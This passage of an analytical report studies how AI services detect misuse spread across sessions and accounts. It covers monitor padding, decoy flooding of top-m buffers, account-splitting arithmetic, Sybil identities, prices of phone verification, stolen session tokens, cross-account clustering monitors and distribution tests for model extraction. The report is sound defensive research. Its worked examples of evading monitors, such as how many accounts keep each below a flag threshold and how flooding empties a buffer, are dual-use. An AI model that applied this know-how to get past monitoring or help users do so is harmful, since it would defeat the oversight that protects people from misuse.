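F1 is high only if precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) are both high. On a scale of 0 to 100, the session-by-session detector scored 61.0, the compression detector 81.8 and Magnet 84.0. The session-by-session detector's flags were usually correct, with a precision of 96.2%, but it caught only 44.6% of attacks. The compression detector caught 72.0% and Magnet 75.0%.

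Magnet and the compression detector catch nearly the same number of attacks. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compression detector caught 121. Most of the improvement over judging sessions separately therefore comes from combining evidence across sessions, and much less from the choice between a buffer and an inventory.

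The test also favours Magnet somewhat. A simulated attack counted as successful if the user obtained at least half the items on an expert-written list, and Magnet flags users who hold a set share of a similar list. Failed attacks went into the harmless group along with real ChatGPT conversations. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what users have obtained, but a service that also wants to find people who try and fail would count some of the test's "false alarms" as correct.

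The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing kits and incendiary devices, and experts had broken both down in advance. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the detector. Magnet's false-positive rate was about 3.6% (6 of the 168 harmless histories). At the earlier base rate of one misuser in 10,000 accounts, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct, compared with roughly 95% in the test.

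Isak and Dressman also added growing numbers of harmless sessions to the attacks. According to their paper's introduction, these sessions weakened the compression detector, but the results section describes all the detectors as "relatively invariant to benign noise dilution". This report's earlier statement about dilution comes from the introduction. The results section is more reliable because it contains the measurements, so ordinary padding did little to weaken the detectors in this test.

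### Decoy flooding

Flooding the buffer did more. The researchers took one session from each attack and added up to 25 copies of its messages, so that the copies would compete with the rest of the attack for the buffer's 20 places. They measured recall on a sample of 100 attacks:

| Copies of the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression detector | 59% | 70% | 64% | 71% | 44% | 43% |
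| Magnet | 73% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, but it was higher with 15 copies than with one, possibly because a few extra copies of a suspicious message make the user look worse, as they would under any rule that adds up suspicion. Recall fell sharply at 20 copies, when a single message could fill every place in the buffer and leave the monitor with one fragment of the attack repeated 20 times. This fits the mechanism described earlier, although the experiment did not check what was in the buffer.

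Some of these changes are probably noise. Under Magnet's rule, extra sessions can't remove a component from the inventory, so Magnet's recall should never fall. Yet it dropped from 73% to 62% before recovering slightly. Either the output of the model that lists the components varied between runs, or the copies caused it to make mistakes. Either way, changes of around ten points don't mean much here, and the compression detector's 16-point fall is not far above that. I think the effect is real, because theory predicts it and it appears at both 20 and 25 copies, but its size is very uncertain.

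The test also used decoys that are easy to defend against. Azarafrooz's memory merges its two most similar entries when it overflows, so exact copies would collapse into one entry and free up the other places. Isak and Dressman's version of the buffer doesn't merge entries. A service could easily remove near-duplicates before filling the buffer, which would be the first defense to try. Neither study tested whether merging also works against more varied decoys.

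### Padding within one conversation

The largest of the newer tests covers single conversations instead of whole accounts. Pramod and colleagues had monitors follow conversations in which a user broke a harmful task into parts for an AI agent. The main sequential monitor reread the whole conversation at every new message and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A simpler monitor saw only the agent's current message.

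Access to history helped the monitors a lot. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the simple monitor caught 78% of the harmful conversations and the sequential one caught 96%. The researchers then padded all 582 harmful conversations by inserting harmless requests between the harmful ones. Recall fell for every monitor that could meet the limit, but only by one to five percentage points. This drop is smaller than one might expect from Chen and colleagues (2025), who had found that harmless steps in between made such attacks harder to recognise.

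But the padding was light, lengthening the average conversation from 30 messages to 42. A typical attack mixed about three harmless requests with seven harmful ones. Users who pad an account can easily add a hundred times as much. The conversations were also synthetic, with one model writing all the agent's messages and the output of its tools. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't show that a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it.

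The monitors gave many harmless conversations very high scores, so it was hard to reduce false positives by raising the cut-off. When the researchers lowered the limit on false positives from 10% to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable cut-off. This matters for anyone who wants to build such a monitor into an account-level detector.

The best monitor raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only half of the attacks. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation that harmed no one. Early alarms are a bigger problem for a system that interrupts conversations than for one that passes accounts to a reviewer. But they still give the reviewer less evidence, and in a padded account there may be a lot of innocent material around the alarm.

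At least some monitors can check long conversations without raising many false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probe raised an alarm in 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%), the longest of which had about a million tokens (word fragments). This is encouraging, since a monitor that checks a session repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. But the sessions contained no misuse, so the test doesn't show whether padding can hide it.

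### How much does padding hurt?

The three account-level studies all support combining evidence across sessions and selecting that evidence before judging it. Selecting the most suspicious messages worked better than using only recent ones or the full log, and using an inventory worked slightly better still. The studies also all show that good memory is not enough, since even the best monitors missed a quarter or more of the attacks in at least one test, with false-positive rates too high for a large service.

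The three studies found different effects from ordinary padding. It was a serious problem for Brown and colleagues' monitors, made the full-log monitor in CSTM-Bench miss a few attacks, and made little difference to Isak and Dressman's detectors. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues used Llama 3 models, which are much weaker than the models in the two later studies.

I suspect the content of the padding matters more. Many of Isak and Dressman's harmless sessions were everyday ChatGPT conversations, which a monitor can easily set aside when it is looking for parts of a phishing kit. Brown and colleagues used padding that was about hazardous subjects too, so a classifier had trouble telling it from the misuse. If this is right, misuse could be much harder to find among a biologist's or security consultant's ordinary work than among a web-shop owner's harmless messages. The detector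 would be weakest on accounts where sensitive questions are part of the job, which are also the accounts it is most likely to flag by mistake.

The studies can't confirm this, because none of them varied only the subject of the padding. They also used short histories. The longest had 400 prompts, while a busy account can have many thousands, and the square-root law predicts that a user can hide more misuse as the record grows. The closest thing to a larger test is Brown and colleagues' 2026 cross-account monitor, which still caught 85% of attack campaigns when there was 100 times as much harmless background traffic as attack traffic. But that background came from other users, and the monitor may still have trouble separating one user's misuse from the same user's ordinary work.

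## What does splitting work across accounts gain, and what does it cost?

Padding fails against a monotone rule, but splitting can succeed because the rule applies to each account separately and every new account starts with an empty record. If a service counts flagged messages, a user with several accounts can stop using each one before it reaches the limit. A detector that tracks which components of an attack each account has collected has the same weakness. If it flags any account that holds three of an attack's five components, three accounts can collect all five without any of them holding more than two.

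The maximum rule is an exception because one sufficiently suspicious message flags whichever account sent it, much as it would with a message-level detector. Splitting doesn't make a flag less likely, but the user loses only the flagged account.

Splitting also scales better than padding. In the earlier square-root example, a user could hide about 16 harmful messages in a history of 1,000. Hiding ten times as many would take 100,000 messages on one account, but only 10,000 if split evenly across ten accounts. But the detector would then have ten chances to catch the user. It caught 38% of such accounts, so all ten would escape less than 1% of the time. How much detection matters to the user depends on whether losing one account endangers the others.

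### A job spread over twenty accounts

Suppose a job needs 100 suspicious messages and the service flags an account at its sixth. Each account can send five without being flagged, so 20 accounts are enough. Suppose each account also has a 5% chance of being exposed in some other way, such as by a tip or a random audit. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the 20 accounts is exposed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

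If catching one account exposes the rest, 36% is also the chance that the whole operation survives. If the service can't link the accounts, the user will lose one of the 20 on average and can replace it.

More generally, if a service flags an account at its *t*-th message, a job of *S* messages needs *A* = *S*/(*t* − 1) accounts, rounded up. If each account is exposed with probability *p*, and an exposure leads the service to all the other accounts with probability *r*, the operation survives with probability (1 − *pr*)^*A*. The table changes one number at a time.

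| Case | Accounts needed | Chance that the operation survives |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 36% |
| Exposure rate of 1% | 20 | 82% |
| Exposure rate of 10% | 20 | 12% |
| Flag at the third message | 50 | 8% |
| Flag at the eleventh message | 10 | 60% |
| Exposure reveals the rest half the time | 20 | 60% |
| Exposure reveals the rest one time in ten | 20 | 90% |

A lower limit forces the user to split the work across more accounts, which helps the service if it can link them, but it also flags more innocent people.

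Linking accounts can help the service even before it catches any of them. Two of these accounts have sent ten suspicious messages between them, so a service that linked just those two and added up their records would flag both. A user who expected this would have to keep each pair to five messages, which takes 40 accounts. The chance that all 40 survive is 13%.

The 36% figure overstates how well the defence works, because closing an account doesn't take back the answers it has already received. If the user works through the accounts one after another and stops at the first exposure, they still finish about 12 accounts' worth of work on average, or 61 of the 100 messages. That may give a spammer most of the profit, but it may be of little use to someone who needs the last piece of a plan.

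Independence is also a strong assumption when one person runs all the accounts. If the same mistake would expose either all 20 or none, the operation survives 95% of the time. But the service could also use whatever the accounts have in common to link them.

### Why one person can hold many accounts

Computer scientists call the use of many identities by one actor a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed it for peer-to-peer networks, where a computer's only information about strangers is the messages they send. A computer can check whether two identities belong to different owners in three ways: ask a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on other members to vouch for them. Douceur showed that the last two don't work under realistic conditions without a trusted authority.

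The only direct test is a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving several computational puzzles within a time limit. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest participant the network wants to admit. Anyone with *ρ* times that participant's resources can pass as *ρ* identities, so if an old laptop can pass, a machine 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 laptops. The network also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass one test and reuse the machine for the next, with no limit on the number of identities.

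Vouching makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs *q* existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who can pass as *q* members can vouch for any number of other fake identities. And if honest members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q*. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that gives the attacker 100 identities.

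An online service has more control than a peer-to-peer network, but a sign-up check has the same problem if a user can pass it repeatedly with the same phone. The service can remember the phone number or impose an ongoing cost, such as a subscription. Douceur found a similar partial exception for storage: a challenger can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, so the attacker can't reuse the space.

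Otherwise the service needs someone else to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution. Douceur warned that a system may depend on such an authority without its designers noticing. For instance, a service that checks phone numbers depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

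### Why honest newcomers pay

If users can get new names for free, a service can't both treat newcomers well and punish misuse effectively, because anyone it punishes can come back as a newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) calculates how much players lose as a result in a simple game. In each period, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, while the cooperator loses 1. After every period, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

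With permanent names, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish anyone who defected in the previous period. If names are free, a player can defect, collect the extra point and return under a new name. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone.

In a more robust arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players exploit them some of the time so that they can become established themselves. Players then prefer to keep their old name, because taking a new one would mean being exploited again. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the share of players who leave each period. If a tenth leave each period, the loss is about 5%, or roughly half a point per player over an average stay of ten periods.

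Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than transferring points from newcomers to established players. Established players have to do enough better than newcomers that nobody gains from cheating and starting again under a new identity, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Other players can't tell a real newcomer from a returning cheat, so both lose points.

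On an AI service, the dues might be lower usage limits or stricter blocking for new accounts. The game doesn't match exactly, since users deal mainly with the company, not each other. Restricting a newcomer also benefits nobody else, so it is more wasteful than the transfer in the model.

An entry fee avoids that waste, but it hurts some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players feel the full fee and wealthy players feel only a hundredth of it. Cheating once gains a player one point, so the fee would have to be at least 100 points to deter the wealthy. At that price, a poor player who expects to earn 10 points in total would never join.

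Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, let the intermediary do this without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Newcomers then don't need to pay dues, because a cheat can't return with a second certificate. Someone could still use other people's identities to get more certificates, but Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs.

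### When another account is worth its price

The cost of splitting work is mostly the cost of the extra accounts. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) model when paying for another identity is worthwhile. In their example, players divide a prize of 10 in proportion to the identities they hold. Each identity costs 0.1, and the other players hold three in total. A player earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one identity and 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two, and the profit keeps growing up to 14 identities. A second identity would be unprofitable only if each cost more than 1.5, fifteen times the price in the example.

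A user splitting work across accounts gains from buying another one if the messages it can carry are worth more to them than the account costs. If a service allows five suspicious messages per account, a $1 account adds 20 cents to the cost of each message. The service can raise that cost by making accounts more expensive or by allowing fewer suspicious messages on each.

### What a verified phone number costs

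The best recent price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to verify a new account by text message on over 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports these averages for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 20, for the job in the example.

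| Country | One verification | Twenty verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms covered.

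At the US price, the phone check would hardly affect a user's decision to split work across accounts. Even if one exposure closed all 20 accounts and the user had to start over each time, they would need 2.8 attempts on average to complete a run and would spend less than $15 on verifications. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

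These prices are for verifications, though, which don't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded over 90% of the time and another only 21%, or almost five attempts per success on average. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, while numbers from ordinary SIM cards are harder to tell from a normal customer's.

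High prices in one country also do little to protect a service that accepts numbers from anywhere. In the month before national elections, prices rose an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see a number's country of origin. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily target another. A user who wants answers from an AI model has no obvious reason to prefer a local number either, so the price in the cheapest country the service accepts probably matters more than the average price.

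Governments have started to act against the supply. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which operate SIM cards in bulk. By September 2025, after Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers but still offered numbers from other countries.

Manipulation was already cheap in 2022/2023, when a NATO research centre's study found that €10 could buy 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. The study covered prices for engagement, not accounts, so it doesn't show whether accounts have become cheaper since.

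### What each check adds

A phone check costs users more if each number works only a few times. According to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, a number can pass the check for a first API key at most three times ever, so 20 accounts need at least seven numbers. OpenAI also refuses landlines, internet-based numbers and premium numbers because they are associated with fraud (*What does phone verification look like?*). That should push users towards more expensive numbers.

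OpenAI's *Rate limits* sets the first paid tier at $5 in total purchases, so reaching it on 20 accounts takes $100. The user can spend that credit on the job itself, so splitting the work adds only the cost of any credit left unused. The payment details may be more useful to the service than the payment, since they can help it link the accounts.

Higher tiers require $100 and $500 in purchases and come with larger monthly allowances. These tiers constrain someone who needs a lot of computing, such as a reseller, but do little to stop the job in the example, which sends five suspicious messages from each account.

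Waiting periods delay users, but a user can wait on many accounts at once. A seven-day wait delays a 20-account job by seven days, not 140, and causes no delay if the user prepared the accounts in advance. The wait works better against a user who has just lost their accounts and needs new ones quickly. In spring 2026, someone replying in the OpenAI forum thread *API account active for two months but still Tier 1* wrote that the second tier required at least $50 in payments and seven days since the first payment. The current tiers list only purchase totals, though OpenAI may still restrict new accounts in ways it doesn't publish.

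Identity checks make splitting work hardest, provided the service limits how many accounts each person can verify. When OpenAI introduced them for organisations in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation. The user needs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. To verify 20 accounts, the user in the example would need 20 people's documents or convincing forgeries.

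OpenAI's verification check is close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, but it doesn't keep users anonymous. It applies only to certain products and models, and OpenAI says that people who fail it keep their existing access. Splitting work across accounts therefore remains easy for any misuse possible with an unverified account.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a government ID and possibly a live selfie in "a few use cases". It also verifies businesses, whose representatives have to show their own ID. The page mentions no limit on how many accounts one person can verify. An ID check discourages people who don't want the company to know who they are, but without such a limit it doesn't by itself stop one person from verifying several accounts. Any ID requirement also shuts out some legitimate users.

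### Bought, rented and stolen accounts

All these checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it now. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes criminals who steal session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. A stolen token lets them skip the password and any second login step. Kirk's team at Okta, a company that sells login security, examined one leaked collection of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of unexpired tokens for major technology and AI providers.

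A stolen account can be harder for a detector to judge than a new one. The owner has already passed the checks and met any other requirements for new users, and their ordinary work serves as padding that the thief didn't have to create. The misuse also counts against the owner. The main clue is a sudden change in how or where someone uses the account, which a rule that only adds up message scores would miss.

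Customers who rent access through a reseller can end up splitting their work across accounts without intending to. Kirk found resellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below standard prices, some of them by collecting free credits through mass sign-ups. One had nearly 900 active users. The AI provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the customers behind them, so an account may mix requests from many customers, and each customer's work may be spread over several accounts. Some customers may not realise that this arrangement breaks the provider's rules.

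Kirk also recorded over 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month at an AI video company, from 251 internet addresses. That averages more than 400 per address, which a company can notice without reading any prompts. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a user's device or password manager, and had not seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracked. Passkeys make bulk registration harder, but they don't prove that each account belongs to a different person.

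Resale also limits what stricter rules for newcomers can achieve. Friedman and Resnick's game has no market in established names, but real users can buy or steal an account that has already paid its dues. Each extra account therefore costs either the price of a new one plus its dues or the price of an established one, whichever is lower. Making new accounts less useful also makes old ones more attractive to thieves, so a service that does this needs to watch for accounts changing hands as well as for new sign-ups.

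## Can monitors link activity that was split across accounts?

As the 20-account example showed, splitting protects a user much less if the service can use one exposed account to find the rest. A service can link accounts through shared identifying details, such as a payment card, device or network address, or through similar content or behaviour.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking accounts through both shared identifiers and similar content. The company accused three AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It traced the accounts to the labs through network addresses and request metadata, and one campaign's accounts also shared payment methods. Its example of similar content was variations of one ordinary-looking prompt that arrived tens of thousands of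 times across hundreds of accounts.

Identity traces are easy to compare, but some are stronger evidence than others. A shared payment card is good evidence that two accounts are linked, while a shared network address may only mean that two strangers attend the same university. Users can also pay to vary these traces across accounts.

The content of requests is harder to vary because the requests still have to contribute to the task. Similar content can show that accounts are being used for related work, but not that one person controls them, since unrelated users may send the same requests.

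### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for grouping conversations across users. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude without staff reading the raw conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by naming the task. The system then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard clustering method groups similar embeddings, and a model writes a title and description for each group.

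To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few accounts. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety work and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts.

In one case, Clio found requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Some of the campaigns Clio found varied their format enough to get past simple text matching. These cases show that content can link accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't estimate how many campaigns Clio missed.

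Clio is also cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it recovered the correct topic category 94% of the time. That test only measured sorting by topic, though, and two accounts with the same topic may have nothing else in common. Anthropic doesn't automatically punish accounts based on Clio's groupings.

Clio needs a pattern to appear in many conversations, so it is poorly suited to detecting rare misuse. Twenty accounts sending five suspicious messages each could easily go unnoticed among millions. Clio also analyses conversations in batches, after users have received their answers.

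### Grouping requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues built their 2026 monitor to group requests quickly enough to refuse them. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of the same text.
3. It compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
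4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, from all accounts, and drops exact duplicates.
5. A second check takes place if the request itself scores fairly high, or if the cluster holds enough suspicious entries and their highest scores add up to more than a threshold. A language model then reads the top entries together and allows or refuses the request.

Each cluster is in effect a top-m buffer with a sum rule, but it covers a kind of activity instead of an account. A user who opens a new account therefore doesn't start with an empty record if the new requests land in the same cluster as the old ones. In the second check, the model is also instructed to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

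Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than regrouping all past conversations each time. Few requests reach the second check, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, the researchers had a weaker AI model plan a cyberattack exercise and pass pieces of it to a stronger model in separate conversations. They hid 50 such tasks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. They then compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but examined only one conversation at a time.

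| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, there were 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 from attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refused about 400 of the harmless ones. Even if it had also refused all 272 attack conversations, only 40% of its refusals would have been correct.

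The 85% recall mentioned earlier comes from a stricter setting that refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, or about 1,170. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01%, or about 2,450, to catch as many campaigns. At that level of recall, using evidence from other accounts roughly halves the number of harmless conversations refused.

The gains at lower false-positive rates are less certain, because with 50 attack tasks the difference between 55% and 65.8% is about five campaigns. Brown and colleagues replayed the tasks against five samples of harmless traffic, but that didn't add new kinds of attack. The harmless traffic also came mostly from ordinary software work, so the false-positive rate could be much higher among security professionals.

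A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. The campaign's other accounts could keep operating, and the results don't show how many of them a reviewer could have found from that refusal. The test therefore shows that seeing other accounts' activity helps a monitor judge a request, but not that it can uncover the whole operation.

### Two months of attempts to beat the monitor

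Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and used 1,159 user IDs to make more than 100,000 attempts. They found that related activity could end up in separate clusters and that ambiguous entries could cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems.

The exercise also showed that the monitor helps against ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People who changed accounts kept reusing variants of the same attack, so the monitor could use their earlier attempts as evidence against later ones. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off.

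This helps most against someone who needs many attempts, since each failure makes the next attempt easier to recognise, and less against someone who succeeds on the first few. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor's advantage over the standard monitor also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, which matters because a large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

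### Testing all the traffic together

A service can also ignore accounts and ask whether a batch of traffic, taken as a whole, looks different from normal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do this for model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers. They compare the embeddings of 1,500 incoming queries with those of past harmless queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

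MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them.

If the two batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The service sets its cut-off by comparing harmless batches with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

Splitting queries across accounts doesn't affect this test, because 75 extraction queries change the batch by the same amount whether they come from one account or 75. But everyone else's traffic dilutes them, just as padding does within an account.

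The amount of dilution is easy to work out. The similarity measure assigns every distribution an average position in a mathematical space, and MMD is the distance between two such positions. Let *b* be the position of harmless traffic and *a* that of extraction traffic. If a fraction *e* of the batch is extraction, its position is (1 − *e*)*b* + *ea*. The difference from harmless traffic is

(1 − *e*)*b* + *ea* − *b* = *e*(*a* − *b*).

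The distance is therefore multiplied by *e*, and its square by *e*². Random noise in the squared measure falls roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries. The signal stands out only if *e*² is large compared with 1/*n*, so the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/*e*². If *e*, the share of extraction, is halved, the service needs four times as many queries.

The experiments fit this reasonably well. On five pairs of attack and harmless data, detection rose with *ne*²:

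| Extraction share | Queries in the batch | *ne*² | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 15 | 93.6% |

Across all 14 pairs, the test detected 59.0% of batches with 5% extraction and 93.7% of batches with 10% extraction. It flagged 0.3% of harmless batches.

If extraction made up only 0.1% of queries, matching the result for 5% would take 2,500 times as much data, or 3.75 million queries. Of these, 3,750 would be extraction, compared with 75 in the smaller batch. The same square-root law applies here, but to the whole service's traffic instead of one account's history. A large service may well have millions of queries to test, but such a small difference is meaningful only if the service's normal traffic is stable enough.

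### When the idea of normal is wrong

The test also depends on a clean reference. If a fraction *c* of the reference is extraction traffic, the same calculation gives a difference of (*e* − *c*)(*a* − *b*). The test then measures the gap between the two shares instead of the amount of extraction.

Liu and colleagues contaminated the reference on purpose, with shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. They didn't present the results in this form, but arranging them by the gap shows how closely they follow the formula:

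| Gap between the extraction shares of the batch and the reference | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 0–1.1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 31.0% |
| 5 | 57.4–62.7% |
| 9 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 90.0–93.9% |

The test tended to flag batches that differed from the reference, whether they contained more extraction or less. When the reference was 5% contaminated, the test flagged 62.7% of entirely harmless batches but only 0.3% of batches with 5% extraction. A service that keeps updating its reference from recent traffic could therefore come to treat a long-running campaign as normal. Keeping an older, trusted reference for comparison would help.

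Harmless traffic also changes on its own. These experiments hide that problem because their harmless test batches came from the same collections as the reference. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using past weeks to set the cut-off. The false alarm rate was supposed to be 1% but was 11.6%.

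Khilar attributes much of the difficulty to coordination among innocent people, such as students asking about the same homework or companies sending templated requests from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most unusual harmless group that week. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of five, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time.

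Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts whose queries differ from normal in the same direction. This helps against padding because harmless messages shrink an account's difference from normal without changing its direction. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar hadn't used to design the detectors, the best one found 50–96% of campaigns in which half of each account's messages were padding, with a false alarm rate of about 2% or less.

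However, the campaigns were unrealistically large. Fifty accounts took part, usually out of a few hundred. When the participating accounts made up 2.5% or less of all accounts, no detector had both a usable false-alarm rate and good recall. Organisations testing a model also looked much like attackers. Groups of three or ten accounts working through a standard set of maths problems set off one of the detectors in about 80% of the development weeks.

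### Starting from accounts already caught

Linking accounts is much easier when the service already knows some of them. In Khilar's content study, one detector's flagged groups consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but included only 12–31% of the campaign. When Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts as a starting point, a search for similar ones recovered 96–100% of the campaign. That result is optimistic, because the search was given the number of accounts to look for and used a cut-off chosen with the test data. Still, it suggests that one shared payment card or one careless request can lead the service to many more accounts than the few it exposes directly.

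The timing of requests can also link accounts, without anyone reading the content. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies software that distributes work among accounts. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending another request. About eight accounts are busy at any moment, so each is busy 20% of the time. If 40 unrelated people were each busy 20% of the time, the number of busy accounts would also average eight, but with a standard deviation of about 2.5. When workers share the accounts, that number hardly varies, because one account becomes busy soon after another stops.

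Khilar tests whether accounts are linked by dividing the variance of their total activity by the sum of their separate variances. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns. When 20% of a group's accounts were already known, ranking other accounts by timing placed the group's remaining members above unrelated accounts 92–100% of the time within 20 minutes, for several common ways of distributing work. The tests included a live system with 742 accounts and recorded traffic from a commercial service with up to 3,069 accounts.

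A search for one common pattern, with no known accounts to start from, failed on the commercial traffic. Some ways of organising the work also leave no timing trace. A legitimate company that shares a queue of jobs among several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign, so a reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

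## What have AI companies seen on their own services?

The largest account networks that AI companies have disclosed were for distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a small one. AI companies routinely distill their own models but object when someone else does it without permission.

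Each saved exchange is one training example, so copying a broad skill takes many of them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions millions of queries. That volume gives a detector plenty of evidence, but a copier doesn't need any particular answer, so losing a tenth of the accounts means losing about a tenth of the data. In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns below collected, so even a ban halfway through a campaign may come too late.

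### Three labs and a network of resellers

The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 produced over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI labs. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

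The labs had other reasons besides avoiding detection for using so many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they needed false accounts to use it at all. Anthropic also thought DeepSeek was spreading requests across accounts to get more answers per hour and to get them reliably.

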